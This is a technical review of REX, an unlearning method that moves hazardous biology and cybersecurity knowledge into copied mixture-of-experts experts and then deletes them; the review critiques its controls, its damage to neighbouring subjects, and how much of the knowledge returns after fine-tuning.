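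The REX experiments used three open models. Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 each have 40 layers with 256 experts per layer, and Gemma 4 has 30 layers with 128. In all three, the router picks eight experts per token. The unwanted domains were biosecurity and cybersecurity, each tested separately on every model, for a total of six settings.

### Copying experts and steering the router

REX begins by finding the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does. For each expert i it computes

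Δ_i = f_i(hazardous) − f_i(general)

where f_i is the share of tokens for which the router picks that expert. An expert that the router picks for 40% of hazardous tokens and 38% of general ones has a difference of 2 points. One with 12% and 3% has a difference of 9, so REX copies the second, although the first processes more hazardous text. Pochinkov and Schoots compared two datasets for the same reason when they looked for coding neurons.

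In each layer, REX copies the eight experts with the largest differences, along with their rows in the router's matrix. It then weakens the originals by a fixed factor between 0.3 and 0.7. At full strength, the originals would compete with the copies for hazardous text, and setting them to zero would badly damage general ability.

Next comes training on both kinds of text, with a rule borrowed from gradient routing:

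| Text | Experts that can process it | Parts that training updates |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | All, including the copies | The copies and the router |
| General | The original experts only | The original experts and the router |

Everything else, including the attention layers and any shared expert, stays frozen. The original experts are still trained on general text but not on hazardous text, so Jin and colleagues expect them to lose their hazardous knowledge, as networks often lose unused skills when trained on something else.

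In four of the six training settings, including biology on Qwen3.5, the copies' learning rate is zero at this stage. Hazardous text then trains only the router, and the copies contain only what they inherited from the original experts. In those settings, "relocating" knowledge means duplicating some experts, weakening the originals and letting them lose the knowledge.

Two penalties steer the router. The first concerns z, the average share of the experts' total weight that goes to the copies:

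- on hazardous text, the penalty is proportional to max(0, 0.75 − z);
- on general text, it is proportional to max(0, z − 0.02).

(For Gemma 4 the first threshold is 0.65.) If the copies receive half the weight on a batch of biology papers, they are 0.25 short of the target, and the penalty pushes the router to give them more weight.

The second penalty prepares the router for ordinary use. During training, a mask keeps general text away from the copies, but afterwards the router can choose any expert. For each general token, REX therefore compares h, the highest score of any copy, with s, the lowest score that still gets an original expert into the top eight:

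rank penalty = average of max(0, 0.1 − (s − h))

If s is 2.00 and h is 1.95, the penalty is 0.05. It drops to zero once the best copy scores 1.90 or less, which is safely outside the top eight.

The steering worked better for biology than for cybersecurity. The copies' share of the weight rose from 17–27% to 65–76% on biology text, but only from 15–22% to 35–47% on cybersecurity text, which had much less training data. On general text, the copies mostly received little weight, except in the Intern-S2 model for biology, where they still received 20.2%, ten times the limit set by the penalty.

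### Removal and cleanup

REX then deletes the copies and their rows in the router. Some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and the frozen parts, so a last step applies RMU, an unlearning method, to the remaining model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both RMU and the tests that Jin and colleagues use to measure hazardous knowledge. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, which serve as proxies for more dangerous knowledge that it deliberately leaves out.

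RMU trains the model to minimise

average of ‖h − c·u‖² on hazardous text + α · average of ‖h − h_before‖² on general text

Here h is a token's hidden state at one early layer, u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far to push h along u, and h_before is the hidden state before the cleanup. The first term replaces the model's internal representation of hazardous text with something meaningless, and the second keeps the representation of general text as it was. In REX, this step changes only feed-forward weights in three early layers. The knowledge in the later layers' weights remains, but hazardous text now reaches those layers in scrambled form.

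Researchers already knew that this kind of scrambling is fragile. Li and colleagues warned that an early version of their method does not stop open models from relearning hazardous information. In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) applied RMU to a Llama 3 model, which then scored 10.8% on the biology test, far below the 25% expected from guessing. After fine-tuning on ordinary web text, it scored 72.0%, slightly above the original model's 71.0%. REX improves on RMU only if removing experts has a more lasting effect than scrambling.

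### How much each step removes

Jin and colleagues measured the two steps separately. The scores below were taken before any fine-tuning, with retained shares in brackets. "RMU only" applies the same cleanup to the original model, without adding or removing experts.

| Hazard test and model | Original | Removal only | RMU only | Removal and RMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 83.2% | 62.9% (65%) | 41.6% (29%) | 32.4% (13%) |
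| Biology, Intern-S2 | 83.4% | 64.3% (67%) | 33.3% (14%) | 29.6% (8%) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 78.9% | 70.2% (84%) | 48.5% (44%) | 33.6% (16%) |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 57.6% | 43.2% (56%) | 31.8% (21%) | 28.2% (10%) |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 58.9% | 45.1% (59%) | 30.9% (17%) | 26.3% (4%) |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 50.8% | 48.1% (90%) | 30.9% (23%) | 29.4% (17%) |

Using both steps gave the lowest score every time, but the cleanup accounted for most of the drop. After removal alone, the models kept between 56% and 90% of their above-chance scores. Deleting the subject-specific experts from DeepSeek-R1 also left most of the targeted ability intact, and on these figures, training a model to concentrate the knowledge first makes little difference.

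The paper's best-known result seems to contradict the table because it compares scores only after the cleanup, with the copied experts put back in and then removed. On Qwen3.5, removing them lowers the biology score from 80.8% to 32.4% and MMLU by only 2.9 points. Before the cleanup, removing the same copies lowered the biology score only from 81.8% to 62.9%. The copies did not change in between, so they cannot have gained any knowledge.

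The knowledge may have existed in both the copies and the original experts, so that removing the copies did limited harm until RMU had disabled the knowledge in the originals. Or the copies may route hazardous text around the scrambled experts, which lets the model use knowledge that remains in its later layers. Jin and colleagues conclude that the copies store the knowledge, which fits the first explanation better. A developer could check by restoring only the copies in the three cleaned layers. If the score recovered, the copies in other layers would have contributed little to the recovery.

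The 2.9 points also exclude the damage from earlier steps. The delivered model scores 77.2% on MMLU, 5.2 points lower than the original Qwen3.5 (82.4%).

### Controls for the removal step

Jin and colleagues also deleted random experts to test whether removing any experts would lower the hazard score. In the Intern-S2 model for biology, deleting the copies lowered it from 79.4% to 64.3%, while deleting eight random original experts per layer left it at 78.9%, averaged over five random draws. MMLU was almost the same in both cases (82.3% and 82.4%), so the drop in the hazard score was specific to deleting the copies.

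Removing eight random experts is a fairly easy control to beat, because the router had learned to send most biology text to the copies and sends little of it to any random eight experts. A more informative control would delete the eight experts per layer that REX would have copied from the untouched model. The paper doesn't include this comparison, which would show whether the copying and training achieve more than simple expert pruning.

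An ablation on the same model tested the parts of the training procedure. The biology scores for the full model below are the sums of the other two columns:

| Training rules | Full model | Copies removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted updates only | 84.2% | 68.4% | 15.8 |
| With general text kept away from the copies | 84.0% | 70.2% | 13.8 |
| With router penalties | 80.7% | 65.9% | 14.8 |
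| With both (REX) | 79.4% | 64.3% | 15.1 |

Jin and colleagues argue that both additions help move knowledge out of the original experts, because REX has the lowest score in the third column. But removal changes the score by about the same amount in every row, and by the most with neither addition. The router penalties lowered the full model's score by about as much as the reduced model's, so they seem to have made the model somewhat worse at biology overall without moving more of its biology into the copies. Each row is a single training run, so gaps of one or two points may be noise.

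Some of the loss may also come from routing. *GRIP* (2026), a study of unlearning in mixture-of-experts models, points out that unlearning can redirect the router away from the experts that hold knowledge of a subject while leaving that knowledge intact. REX keeps the router fixed during the RMU step but changes it in the training beforehand. Once the copies are removed, the retrained router sends biology text to the original experts it ranks next, which may not be the ones that hold the most biology knowledge. A low score straight after removal could therefore be partly due to the router bypassing knowledge that is still in the model.

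### Damage to neighbouring subjects

MMLU has ten biology and health subjects, which make up 15% of its questions. Doshi and Stickland also used a list of ten, from anatomy and nutrition to professional medicine and virology. After REX removed hazardous biology, these subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the total drop in MMLU score. Removing cybersecurity had a similar effect on the four computer-science subjects, which make up only 3% of the questions.

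| Domain removed and model | Neighbouring subjects | All other subjects | Neighbours' share of the decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% | 57% |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% | 75% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% | 58% |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 81.8% → 58.5% | 82.5% → 81.4% | 40% |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 87.4% → 72.1% | 85.0% → 84.4% | 46% |
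| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 69.7% → 47.3% | 74.5% → 72.7% | 27% |

The models without hazardous biology kept 94% to 98% of their above-chance scores in unrelated MMLU subjects but only 62% to 68% in biology and health. Averaging over all of MMLU hides most of this loss, but a hospital using the model would notice it immediately.

The cleanup is not the main cause of the loss, at least on Intern-S2, where RMU alone left the model at 85.8% in biology and health and the full procedure left it at 68.2%. Jin and colleagues see this gap as a sign of thorough removal, because RMU suppresses answers to the hazard test but leaves related knowledge in place, while removing experts takes out the related knowledge too. Entanglement between hazardous and ordinary biology would also produce the gap. The selection rule picks experts that hazardous papers use more than general web text does, and those experts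 are likely to serve ordinary biology as well, which the rule does nothing to protect. Using ordinary biology papers in place of the web text might separate the two better.

RMU is not always so precise. On Gemma 4, a separately tuned RMU model with a similar hazard score also fell to 60.4% in biology and health, about the same as REX. With Li and colleagues' early version of RMU, scores dropped sharply in virology and computer security but held up well in college biology and college computer science.

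The paper does not test programming, the domain most obviously related to cybersecurity. The closest evidence that removal might harm related skills is Gemma 4's score on grade-school maths, which fell from 71.4% to 53.6% when REX removed cybersecurity and recovered to 69.9% after fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning before and after removal

REX's main claim is that the removal lasts. To test this, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned every model on the same 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions and answers, with the life-science material removed. They fine-tuned the models from rival methods after unlearning, but for REX they put the copies back into the cleaned model, fine-tuned this full model, and then deleted the copies again.

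They also ran REX in the same order as its rivals, fine-tuning the reduced model directly. This control is in the ablation section, and it matters more than its place there suggests. The table shows hazard scores before and after fine-tuning. (The RMU models here are the separately tuned ones, so their starting scores differ from those above.)

| Hazard test and model | RMU | REX, fine-tuned before the final removal | REX, fine-tuned after removal |
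|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, Qwen3.5 | 44.1% → 78.3% | 32.4% → 42.8% | 32.4% → 63.0% |
| Biology, Intern-S2 | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 29.2% → 60.8% | 33.6% → 41.3% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
| Cybersecurity, Qwen3.5 | 27.5% → 40.6% | 28.2% → 27.3% | 28.2% → 35.9% |
| Cybersecurity, Intern-S2 | 35.7% → 51.2% | 26.3% → 29.8% | 26.3% → 35.9% |
| Cybersecurity, Gemma 4 | 26.8% → 35.7% | 29.4% → 34.0% | 29.4% → 35.7% |

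The middle column shows what a developer can achieve before release by finishing all training with the copies in place and then deleting them. This is useful because a model normally goes through several rounds of training before it is released. The same run also produces the full model for authorised users, which scored 2.3 to 6.0 points lower on the hazard tests than the original model given the same fine-tuning.

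Somebody who downloads the released model does not get the copies, so any further training acts on the reduced model alone, as in the last column. Jin and colleagues motivate REX by saying that people routinely fine-tune open models after release. For that case, the relevant result on Qwen3.5 is the rise from 32.4% to 63.0%, not the 42.8% in the abstract. The exact test would be to fine-tune the final released version a second time, which they did not do.

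For biology on Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores in the last column nearly match those after removal without cleanup (62.9% and 64.3%). Ordinary fine-tuning seems to have undone the RMU step but not the effect of removing the experts. In the other four settings, the scores stayed below the removal-only level, so some of the cleanup's effect remained.

The fine-tuning is very unlikely to have taught the models hazardous biology, because its data contained no life-science material and it raised the original Qwen3.5's score by less than a point. The retained weights must therefore have held most of what the reduced model regained, much as the facts recovered in Deeb and Roger's test must have survived unlearning. On this evidence, Qwen3.5 without its copies still held at least 65% of its above-chance ability on the biology test. Scores on ordinary biology and health subjects also rose by 6 to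 9 points when the researchers fine-tuned the full models before removal, again without biology data.

Removing experts had a lasting effect even in the less favourable order, when fine-tuning came after the final removal. The best rival methods scored 76.0%, 75.6% and 60.8% on biology for the three models after fine-tuning, and REX was still ahead by 13, 11 and 5 points. When fine-tuning came before the final removal, REX led by 20 to 33 points. On cybersecurity, in the less favourable order, REX led by about 4 to 5 points on two models and had no lead on Gemma 4.

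### Why the order matters

Jin and colleagues attribute the advantage of fine-tuning before deletion to the routing. When a token relates to the unwanted domain, the router sends it to the copies, so the copies absorb whatever the training teaches about it. The developer then deletes the copies. This resembles the absorption that Cloud and colleagues described. Absorption may well be part of the explanation, but when the unwanted domain is biology, training data without life sciences should contain few such tokens.

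Training the full Qwen3.5 may also do little to repair the scrambled experts, because with the copies back in place it already scores 80.8% on the biology test. In the reduced model, only the scrambled experts are available, so training that needs them will tend to repair them. Intern-S2 fits this explanation. Its full model scored only 61.9% before fine-tuning, so the copies compensated for less of the damage, and its reduced version regained the most (25 points). The cybersecurity results don't show this pattern, and three models are too few to settle the question.

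The small rises in the middle column may not reflect hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology test, which is enough to explain a score of 42.8% but not one of 63.0%. Running the models on their reduced set of questions would be an easy way to check how much the lower scores depend on knowledge.

### One set of experts for two domains

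The same laboratory has since used REX in a larger safety project. *Safin-1.5* (2026) describes a model with 256 experts per layer to which the developers added 16 copies per layer, chosen to cover biology and cybersecurity together. One deletion then removed both. The results follow the earlier pattern closely:

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.6% | 58.3% | 82.3% |
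| RMU only | 56.9% | 32.7% | 82.0% |
| RMU only, then fine-tuned | 81.7% | 47.2% | 82.4% |
| REX | 36.2% | 29.5% | 78.9% |
| REX, fine-tuned before the final removal | 40.8% | 32.5% | 80.2% |
| REX, fine-tuned after removal | 64.0% | 41.8% | 80.7% |

The results in the last row are close to the earlier biology results for Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, so the difference between the two orders is unlikely to come from one unusual run. The developers then gave the full model safety training to resist attempts to draw out harmful answers, and deleted the copies again. The hazard scores rose only slightly, to 43.7% and 33.2%.

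This suggests that a developer can keep updating a model for some time without the removed knowledge returning to the released version, provided every update is made to the full model. The developer must then store and protect that full model, which still has the hazardous knowledge. *Safin-1.5* covers only one model and one round of updating, so it does not show whether small increases would add up over many updates. After the ordinary fine-tuning, MMLU was also about two points below the original, and the paper does not report biology and health separately from the other subjects.

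### Comparisons still missing

Jin and colleagues compared REX with nine unlearning methods and excluded any that had ruined the model. Gradient ascent, for example, which trains a model to predict hazardous text badly, reduced Qwen3.5's score to 25.0% on the biology test, the score expected from guessing, but also to 28.1% on MMLU and zero on grade-school maths.

None of the nine methods in the comparison was designed to withstand later fine-tuning. *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning* (2025) adds a training penalty to make unlearning withstand it, and reports that unlearning was on average 23% more robust than with RMU across six fine-tuning tasks. The REX paper cites this work but does not compare REX with it. Since REX's main claimed advantage is persistence, this method would be a more demanding comparison than the nine, especially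 if the REX model were fine-tuned after removal.

REX also has not been compared with a model trained on filtered data. All the fine-tuning in both papers used ordinary instructions or safety data, and neither paper reports retraining on the unwanted domain, as Roland and colleagues did to test GRAM. A small mixture-of-experts model would be enough for both the baseline comparison and the retraining test, since REX needs only a router and experts.
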